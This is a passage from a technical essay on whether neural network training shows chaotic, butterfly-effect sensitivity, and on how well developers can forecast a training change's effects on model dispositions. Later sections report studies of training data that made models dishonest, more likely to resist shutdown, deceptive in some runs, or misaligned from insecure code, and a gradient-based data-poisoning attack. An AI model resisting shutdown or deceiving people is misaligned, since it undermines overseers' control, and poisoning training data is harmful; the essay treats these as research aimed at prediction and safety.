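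Differences therefore grow at different rates in different directions, but there is little sign that they spread from one direction to the next. Belrose and Scherlis nudged the network along one of the 3,000 neutral directions, with nudges ranging over seven orders of magnitude. Each nudge kept almost the same size and direction through training and had very little effect on anything else. Nudges along the most strongly magnified direction did spread to other directions once they were large enough. But changes along the magnified directions already affect the network's answers to ordinary test images, so an error there doesn't need to spread before it affects those answers. The experiment also compares only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show how fast errors grow at particular moments or how long they take to pass from one group of directions to another.

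Another candidate is the rare and common features of the training data, where rare words, for example, would correspond to small eddies. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word. After a short initial phase, the models' predictions moved sharply closer together, then sharply apart, and finally slowly together again. This last step was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Models came to agree faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones.

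Disagreement is greatest in the finest details, as it would be on a ladder, but there are two reasons to doubt that interpretation. Small eddies in the weather change quickly, whereas what a model has learned about a rare word probably changes slowly, because the word seldom comes up in training. Also, if disagreement about rare words kept spreading to common ones, predictions for common words should drift apart, but in the larger models agreement improved late in training. Neither point is decisive. The models began far apart because they had different seeds, so the experiment could not follow a small difference as it spread.

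Nobody has measured whether a difference confined to rare words reaches common ones, how long that would take, or how long a difference takes to pass between directions of the loss. Without these times, nobody can say whether the series they would form has a finite sum.

### The argument from continuity

Taken strictly, the third butterfly effect means that the error at some future time stays above a certain level unless the initial error is exactly zero. Lorenz contrasted this with systems in which a forecaster can make the later error as small as desired by reducing the initial error enough.

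On paper, training is a system in which small enough errors stay small. Suppose that no single update can stretch the difference between two copies of a network by more than a factor M. Mathematicians call such an update Lipschitz. After T updates,

final difference ≤ M^T × initial difference.

A training run has a finite number of updates and parameters, so M^T is finite. A small enough initial difference therefore keeps the final difference below any chosen size. If the initial difference is zero, so is the final one, which is why an exact repeat of a run produces the same model. The formula also means that two copies need at least ln(Δ/δ₀)/ln M updates to move from a distance δ₀ to a distance Δ, and this minimum grows without limit as δ₀ shrinks.

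The guarantee is sound but may be useless in practice. Even if M is only 1.01, 25,000 updates could multiply a difference by about 10¹⁰⁸. An ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so a computer can't store a difference small enough for the guarantee to help.

Two-dimensional fluid flow is also predictable indefinitely in principle but not in practice. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that solutions to the standard equations for such flow depend continuously on their starting state, which seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconciled the two results by examining the fluid's counterpart of M^T. When p is below 3, this factor grows exponentially as a model includes finer eddies, while moving the initial error into finer eddies reduces its size much more slowly. The reduction would catch up with the growth only in a model fine enough to include the eddies that viscosity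 damps out, and weather models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse for that.

Continuity alone therefore doesn't rule out a practical limit in training. A larger neural network might be the counterpart of a finer weather model. If M grew fast enough with the number of parameters, prediction could approach a limit as networks got larger, even though no single network had one. Nobody has measured this. The little evidence available suggests the opposite, since Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found that networks were less sensitive to small changes when made wider and shallower.

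The argument also has an exception. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they combine straight-line functions joined at kinks, and the gradient can jump at a kink. For example, the loss |w| has a gradient of 1 when w is positive and −1 when w is negative. Suppose one copy is at w = 10⁻¹⁰ and another is at w = −10⁻¹⁰. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first moves to about −0.1 and the second to about 0.1, so a single update increases the distance between them a billionfold. If they had started even closer together on opposite sides of zero, they would still have ended up about 0.2 apart.

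Here no finite M exists and the guarantee fails. But unless a run lands exactly on a kink, a small enough nudge will keep both copies on the same side of every kink they pass, and their final difference will still shrink with the initial one. If the chance of straddling a kink is proportional to the distance between the copies, copies ten times closer together will train for about ten times as long before they straddle one. Kinks can therefore make two runs separate suddenly, but they probably don't set a limit to prediction that better measurement cannot extend.

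### One bit and one rounding error

In practice, the smallest change a computer can make is sometimes enough to produce the full effect, and this is the closest training comes to the third sense. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed the last binary digit of one weight in a small image network, which might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training photographs, the accuracy of the original and changed networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy.

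They then trained 100 networks for each of several sources of variation, varying only that source. The table shows how much accuracy varied between runs and how often two trained networks disagreed about a photograph.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| All the starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| The order of the data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
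| Rounding in the graphics processor's software | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

A small language model showed the same pattern, with 17.3% disagreement for new starting weights and 17.7% for a one-bit change. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, runs did not diverge during training after a one-bit change, and they gave identical answers at the end. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

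The rounding result matters because it happens unintentionally. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in a varying order because this is faster. Summers and Dinneen could switch the variation off, but this reduced speed by about 15%.

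This also happens in much larger models. Chang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model three times from the same starting weights, with the same seed, code and settings. The runs already differed at the first update. By update 100, the relative difference between two runs was about 2%, whether they shared a machine or used separate machines with the same type of processor. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause is a part of the attention calculation that adds numbers in a varying order.

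These results resemble what Palmer calls a singular limit, in which a tiny error has a qualitatively different effect from no error. An exact copy of a network trains to the same result, but a copy with one altered bit may end up about as different from the original as a network trained with a new seed. If a developer's hardware rounds unpredictably, recording the starting weights more precisely won't solve this problem.

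Some training runs, however, don't meet Lorenz's definition, which requires two nearly identical states to become as different as two randomly chosen ones. When Summers and Dinneen trained networks on handwritten digits, an easier task, a one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30% of the images, compared with 0.54% for new starting weights. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the final weights of a repeated run were far from the original's, with a cosine similarity of 0.110, but those of runs with different seeds were even less alike, with a similarity of 0.0004.

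*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that a perturbation of 10⁻⁵ to a language model's weights at a sensitive point in pre-training changed its most probable next word in 35.7% of cases after only 200 updates. It also changed 16.2% of the model's answers on benchmark tests, though the loss stayed close to that of the unperturbed model. The effect persisted for perturbations of different sizes and for up to 2,000 updates, and it also appeared in models with a billion parameters.

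An effect that persists whatever the size of the perturbation resembles the third sense, but this one can be reduced. The sensitivity was concentrated in particular periods of training, and stabilising training at well-chosen times cut the changed predictions to 0.83%. This raised the loss by 0.11, which means the model gave the correct next word a probability about 10% lower on average. A developer can evidently accept a slightly worse model to make training more predictable, whereas a forecaster can't make the atmosphere calmer.

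### Why ordinary sensitivity looks the same at the end

In practice, the difference between two training runs stops growing at about the level seen between networks with unrelated seeds, well before they disagree on every answer. Once it has stopped growing, you can no longer tell from its size how small it was at the start. A perturbation of one bit and one a million times larger will have much the same final effect, provided that both had time to grow.

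Jiménez-González and colleagues measured an average growth rate of 0.68 per update in their digit-recognition network, which shows how little time this can take. At that rate, the horizon formula gives the times in the middle column below, where "separated" means that the difference has reached 1. The right-hand column shows what the times would be if each hundredfold reduction in the perturbation added only half as much time as the previous one.

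| Size of the perturbation | Updates until separated, ordinary sensitivity | Updates until separated, with a ceiling (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20.3 | 11.9 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 27.1 | 12.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 33.9 | 13.1 |

In the right-hand column, no perturbation, however small, can delay the separation beyond about 13.5 updates. In the middle column, the delay grows by 6.8 updates with each smaller perturbation. After 40 updates, every pair of runs in the table has separated, so a researcher who looked only then could not tell the two columns apart. Summers and Dinneen made their main comparison after 500 passes through the data. Their results show that a one-bit change is enough to separate runs, but they don't establish whether an even smaller change would have delayed the separation further.

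### Shrinking the perturbation

To decide between the two columns, researchers have to record when runs separate as they shrink the perturbation by many factors of ten. Palmer describes a similar experiment in weather forecasting, in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the initial error by 1,000. If errors doubled every three days at every size, this would add about 30 days to a forecast. But in the physics-based models, the small-scale errors were no longer saturated, and they grew rapidly and came to dominate, as expected from Lorenz's argument. An AI weather model did not reproduce this growth.

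To test this in training, researchers could perturb one of two copies of a network, as Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues did. The computer would have to do its arithmetic in a fixed order, preferably with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, compared with seven for 32-bit numbers. The researchers would choose a threshold in advance, such as disagreement on 5% of test questions, and record the update at which each pair crosses it. They would repeat this in several random directions, with perturbations from 10⁻² down to perhaps 10⁻¹⁴, and plot the time to separation against perturbation size on a logarithmic scale.

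The points should lie on a straight line under ordinary sensitive dependence, but the line should bend and level off under the third sense of the butterfly effect. Repeating the experiment with more digits would show whether a bend came only from rounding. If it did, the bend would move to smaller perturbations, but if the limit on prediction were real, the bend would stay where it was.

The line could also turn sharply upwards if runs amplify differences only for a short period early in training, because very small perturbations may then never reach the threshold. For example, if differences grow at a rate of 0.1 per update for 125 updates and then stop, they can grow about 270,000-fold, so a perturbation smaller than about four millionths would never reach a size of 1. More precise control of the starting point would then extend prediction even further than under ordinary sensitivity, which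 is the opposite of what the third sense implies.

Even if better measurement could not extend prediction past some limit, that would not show that differences had spread upward from fine details. Durran and Gingrich warn that errors that begin in large eddies become noticeable first in small ones, so a researcher can easily mistake where they started. To find where differences start in training, too, a researcher would have to perturb one scale at a time and follow the difference from there.

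Danovski and colleagues came closest to running this test, on their 83-parameter network. At a learning rate of 1, they measured how fast runs separated for perturbations from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁴. The average growth rate settled at about 0.33 per update as the perturbations shrank. If the time to separation had an upper limit, the average rate would have kept rising, because smaller differences would have had further to grow in almost the same time. Instead the rate levelled off, as ordinary sensitive dependence predicts. At that rate, each tenfold reduction in the perturbation delays separation by about seven updates, and the reduction from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁴ delays it by about 84.

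The result is weak evidence about large models. The network had only 83 parameters, which leaves hardly any room for a hierarchy of scales, and it trained on its full dataset at a constant learning rate. Danovski and colleagues also left out cases that an exponential curve fitted badly, so they may have excluded any that behaved differently.

A similar comparison exists for a language model, though not for its training. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examined loops that feed the output of a half-billion-parameter model back into it, using 64-bit arithmetic. Each loop ran twice from the same start, so only rounding could make the two runs differ. The two runs' most probable words came to differ in 173 of the 192 loops classed as chaotic, but in only 7 of the 192 that settled into a repeating cycle. For the chaotic loops, the study then compared the time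 each pair took to separate with the time the horizon formula gives for that pair's growth rate and smallest difference.

Nobody has published an equivalent test for language model training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* already varies the size of the perturbation, but it mainly reports how many predictions changed after a fixed number of updates. Recording when the predictions first diverge for each perturbation size would turn its experiments into that test.

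## What can be predicted about a training change in advance

Researchers can forecast some effects of a training change very accurately, such as how a model's loss on a particular question will change if they remove 1% of the training examples. Their forecasts of dispositions are much rougher, often right about the direction of a change but wrong about its size. Nobody has shown that any method can predict how a training change will affect rare dispositions.

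In his 1972 talk, Lorenz similarly suggested that weekly average temperatures and weekly rainfall may be predictable further ahead than whole weather patterns. If a storm arrives on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the forecasts for both days are wrong, but the forecast of the week's rainfall is still right. In training, researchers can average over many updates, questions or runs.

### The averaged path of training

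At the edge of stability, where the sharpness of the loss stays near 2/η, a network bounces across a narrow valley in the loss while drifting slowly along it. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that this motion is "often chaotic" when the network bounces in several directions at once. They could still predict the path left after averaging out the bounces, using an equation they call a central flow.

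The simplest case has only one bouncing direction, u. Let w̄ be the averaged position, x the network's current distance from it along u, S the sharpness and L the loss. The gradient at the network's actual position is then approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness at w̄. Over time x is positive about as often as it is negative, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term does not, because x² is never negative. The bounces therefore push the network towards less sharp regions, and the averaged path follows

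dw̄/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². To find σ², Cohen, Damian and colleagues used the fact that the sharpness stays near 2/η. The bounces must lower the sharpness exactly as fast as ordinary training would raise it, which requires

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|².

For example, if −∇L · ∇S is 3 and |∇S|² is 600, then σ² is 0.01, so the typical bounce extends about 0.1 to either side. This calculation requires no information about any individual bounce.

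Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran the flow and real training from the same starting parameters in a range of small networks. The two generally stayed close and gave matching predictions. Even before the bouncing starts, existing proofs allow the gap between gradient descent and a smooth path to grow exponentially, at a rate set by the most negative curvature. The actual gap is much smaller, and nobody has explained why.

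The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates and in networks with kinks. The 2024 version also applies only to training on the full dataset without momentum, a common technique in which each update partly continues the previous ones. The flow takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks, which makes it more useful for explaining training than for planning a run.

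Researchers have since removed some of these limits. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the bounces, which reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η before settling. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the central flow a more rigorous mathematical basis, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) extends it to momentum. Random batches are harder to handle, because training on them may not oscillate around any single smooth path. None of this work predicts how new training examples would change a model's dispositions.

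### Gradients through a whole training run

A second approach starts from a run that has already finished and predicts how it would have ended with slightly different data. Give each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. With the seed and all other settings fixed, the finished model's loss on a test question depends only on these weights. Call this function f(w). The first-order estimate of the loss with new weights is

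f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ − 1),

where f(1) is the loss with all weights equal to 1, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight of example i increases. Removing a set of examples should therefore change the loss by minus the sum of their g values. If two examples have g values of −0.020 and 0.005, removing both should raise the loss by 0.015.

Computing g is difficult because changing an example's weight affects every later update. In principle, a computer can work backwards from the final loss through each update, but this requires the network's state at every step. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoided storing every state by saving a few and rerunning stretches of training to recover the rest. For a run of 1,024 updates, one version of their method would keep about 64 states at a time and require as much computation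 as three training runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested the resulting forecasts. They removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained the network and compared the actual loss on a test example with the forecast, repeating this for many random subsets. For a small image network, the rank correlation between forecast and actual losses averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The forecasts became less accurate when they removed up to 20% of the data, because the effects of larger changes no longer simply add up.

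### Why sensitive dependence does not ruin these forecasts

At first sight, such accuracy seems impossible if changing one weight can send a network to a different solution. A network with a single parameter shows where the conflict lies. Let d be the amount by which the parameter changes per unit of change in an example's weight. At each update that uses the example,

new d = (1 − ηh)d − η × (the example's gradient),

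where h is the curvature. The factor 1 − ηh is the one that makes nearby runs separate or converge. If its size were 1.5 at every update, d would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold after about 220 updates.

Engstrom and colleagues ran into this kind of problem in standard training, where the gradients through the run were often infinite and generally useless. The gradients became useful only when training responded smoothly to the data, meaning that doubling a small change roughly doubled its effect. To measure smoothness, they altered 1,000 training images slightly, then altered them by the same amount again, and trained a network on each version. They then checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction both times. Wider networks and networks with scaled-down outputs were smoother, and some of the smoothest were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

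Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary updates before the forecast began were also enough to make training smooth. This fits experiments by Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, in which sensitivity to a small change fell sharply within the first 125 updates and wider networks were more stable. The forecasts work largely because they are made outside the conditions in which small changes matter most. In those smoother conditions, a finite gradient means that the effect shrinks in proportion to the change, which would not happen under a limit of Lorenz's third kind.

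Fixing the seed matters just as much. For a new run with an unknown seed, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any forecast into two parts:

(forecast − average outcome over seeds)² + variance of the outcome over seeds.

If a forecast of the loss is 0.01 away from the average across runs, and the losses of different runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected squared error is 0.0001 + 0.0025. A perfect forecast of the average would still leave 96% of that error. Averaging forecasts for many seeds reduces the first term but doesn't change the second.

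Computation is another obstacle. Each test question requires three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 1,000 questions would require several thousand times as much. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by combining many questions in each backward pass and estimating the separate effects from the results. The method was tested on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

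Researchers can also use these gradients to change a model deliberately. Engstrom and colleagues used them to corrupt a small part of an image dataset, which cut a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%. But the forecasting tests covered only the loss on particular examples after training data was removed at random. They did not involve adding thousands of examples with a common theme, such as insecure code, or predicting how often a chatbot would lie.

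### Measuring a trait in the training data

Developers most want to forecast a model's dispositions, but their forecasts can be badly wrong. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset for teaching business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The company found only after releasing the model that this data had made it more dishonest.

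One way to look for such effects uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil. To find it, researchers ask the model the same questions under instructions that call for the trait and under instructions that call for its opposite. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the vector v is the difference between the two average activations:

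v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

To screen a dataset, researchers measure how far, on average, the activations for its answers lie along v, then subtract the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. Without the subtraction, stories about villains might score highly even if the model would have written much the same stories and so had little to learn from them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that datasets with larger differences tended to produce larger increases in the trait.

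This only works if v still represents the same trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to think it does, because directions found early in pre-training could still bring out the same traits after later training. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to find a direction for some traits. A developer also has to name a trait before looking for it, so a low score for evil would not rule out an increase in some other bad disposition.

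*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that needs no list of trait directions. The method averages the model's activations over the training data. Before the model is trained on that data, a multiple of this average is added to its activations as it answers test questions, to see how the answers change. The datasets contained hidden preferences that neither people nor AI models could find by reading the data. The table shows how often the language model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

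| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is far too low, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also cut New York's rate sharply, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference did not cause most of the fall. Adding an average activation to the model probably cannot reproduce such side effects.

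The results also depend on what multiple of the average one adds. With four of the Reagan examples, a multiple of 2 gave a forecast of 17.6%, but a multiple of 3 gave 0% because the model's output became nonsense. Wang, Xu and colleagues reported the best result from a range of multiples, which may overstate the method's accuracy. The method's main advantage is speed, since the panda forecast took about 18% of the computing time of actual fine-tuning.

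Li and colleagues forecast misalignment from a prompt's distance from the training data. Their forecast is better at predicting where misalignment will appear than how much there will be. They also fitted a direction that predicts how rewording a question changes the answers, but fitting it requires scores from the misaligned model, so it can only be done after training that model.

### Human and AI forecasters

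A person or an AI model can also read the training data and guess its effects. To test this, Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets with side effects that readers would not expect. It produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each, covering eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

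They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because a dataset often caused several of the behaviours and naming any of them counted as correct. The best AI model, a version of GPT-5.6, was right in 86%.

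These scores overstate the forecasters' skill. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the AI model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so forecasters would probably do better on ordinary training data.

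One of the search methods used gradients, rewarding a text generator for examples that, in a single update, made answers showing the behaviour more likely than neutral answers. So gradients carry some information about dispositions. But a forecast has to be right about whatever data a developer has, while a search only has to find some data that works.

Two other projects aim to improve such forecasts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a test covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, which is easier than predicting how common it will become. The project's own forecaster did well above chance without running the model. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes a method for predicting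 which behaviours reinforcement learning on a set of preferences will strengthen or weaken.

### Several seeds, checkpoints and smaller models

The most direct way to forecast the effects of a training change is to make the change, train several models with different seeds and report the range of outcomes. Meteorologists call the weather version of this an ensemble forecast.

A small ensemble gives a fairly unreliable range. If nothing distinguishes the next run from the n runs in the ensemble, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1. The chance that it will come first or last, and so fall outside the ensemble's range, is therefore

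2/(n + 1).

The chance that another run of the same training setup falls outside the range of the first n runs is 2/(n + 1). With five runs, that chance is one in three, and reducing it to 5% takes 39 runs. The formula assumes no ties, but it holds whether the outcomes follow a bell curve or form separate clusters.

A developer may be able to afford 39 fine-tuning runs, but almost none could pre-train a large model 39 times. The pre-trained model is also usually fixed before fine-tuning begins. This removes much of the uncertainty, since Chang and colleagues found that models sharing a pre-training run refused nearly the same requests.

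Branching from a checkpoint takes less compute than repeating the whole run. If a developer saves the model 80% of the way through a run and finishes it with five different seeds, the total compute is 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 full runs. But the ensemble shows only the variation that arises in the last fifth of training. Testing checkpoints during training can also reveal a problem early, though misalignment from training on insecure code appears so late that an early checkpoint can look safe.

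Testing a change on small models saves the most compute. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. If both are a tenth as large, a run takes about a hundredth of the compute, and twenty small runs take about a fifth as much as one large run. These runs are useful for prediction only if the small models behave like the large one.

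Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether an effect found in one model carries over to others. They found all their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. The behaviour became significantly more common in all five models in 72% of cases, and in the largest model in 82%. Unexpected effects carried over less often. The behaviour increased in all five models 53% of the time when the three AI models that read the dataset had all failed to predict it, and 84% of the time when all three had predicted it.

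Ye and colleagues selected datasets that had an effect on the small model, so their figures show how often an effect in a small model also appears in a larger one. A developer checking for safety needs to know instead how often a dataset that seems harmless in a small model is harmful in a large one. Insecure code is one such dataset, since it had no significant effect on most of the smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

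Small models can also be a poor guide to how much runs vary. Zhao and colleagues found clusters of outcomes only in the smaller models on one task and only in the deeper models on another. Even with the same model, Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets no longer produced the behaviour when they repeated the fine-tuning.

### Rare dispositions

A disposition may appear in only a few of a model's answers. If a model gives 3,000 harmless answers in a row, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million conversations a day would produce 1,000 harmful answers. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* identifies this difference in scale between testing and use as a major difficulty in designing safety tests. The paper deals with existing models, whereas predicting the effect of a training change means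 estimating a rare rate twice, for the model with and without the change. Detecting that a change had doubled a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take more than two million answers from each model.

A disposition may also be rare because it appears in few runs. If 1 in 50 runs produces a deceptive model, an ensemble of five runs will include no deceptive model about 90% of the time. Such rare models would hardly change the average over runs, so a researcher could predict that average perfectly and still know little about the danger.

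Most of these methods also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. In one exception, Ye and colleagues gave an AI model examples from each dataset and asked it to list four possible side effects, without telling it which behaviours they were studying. For 81% of the datasets, at least one guess at least partly matched the behaviour that the search had aimed for. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the eight behaviours and already knew how to test for them.
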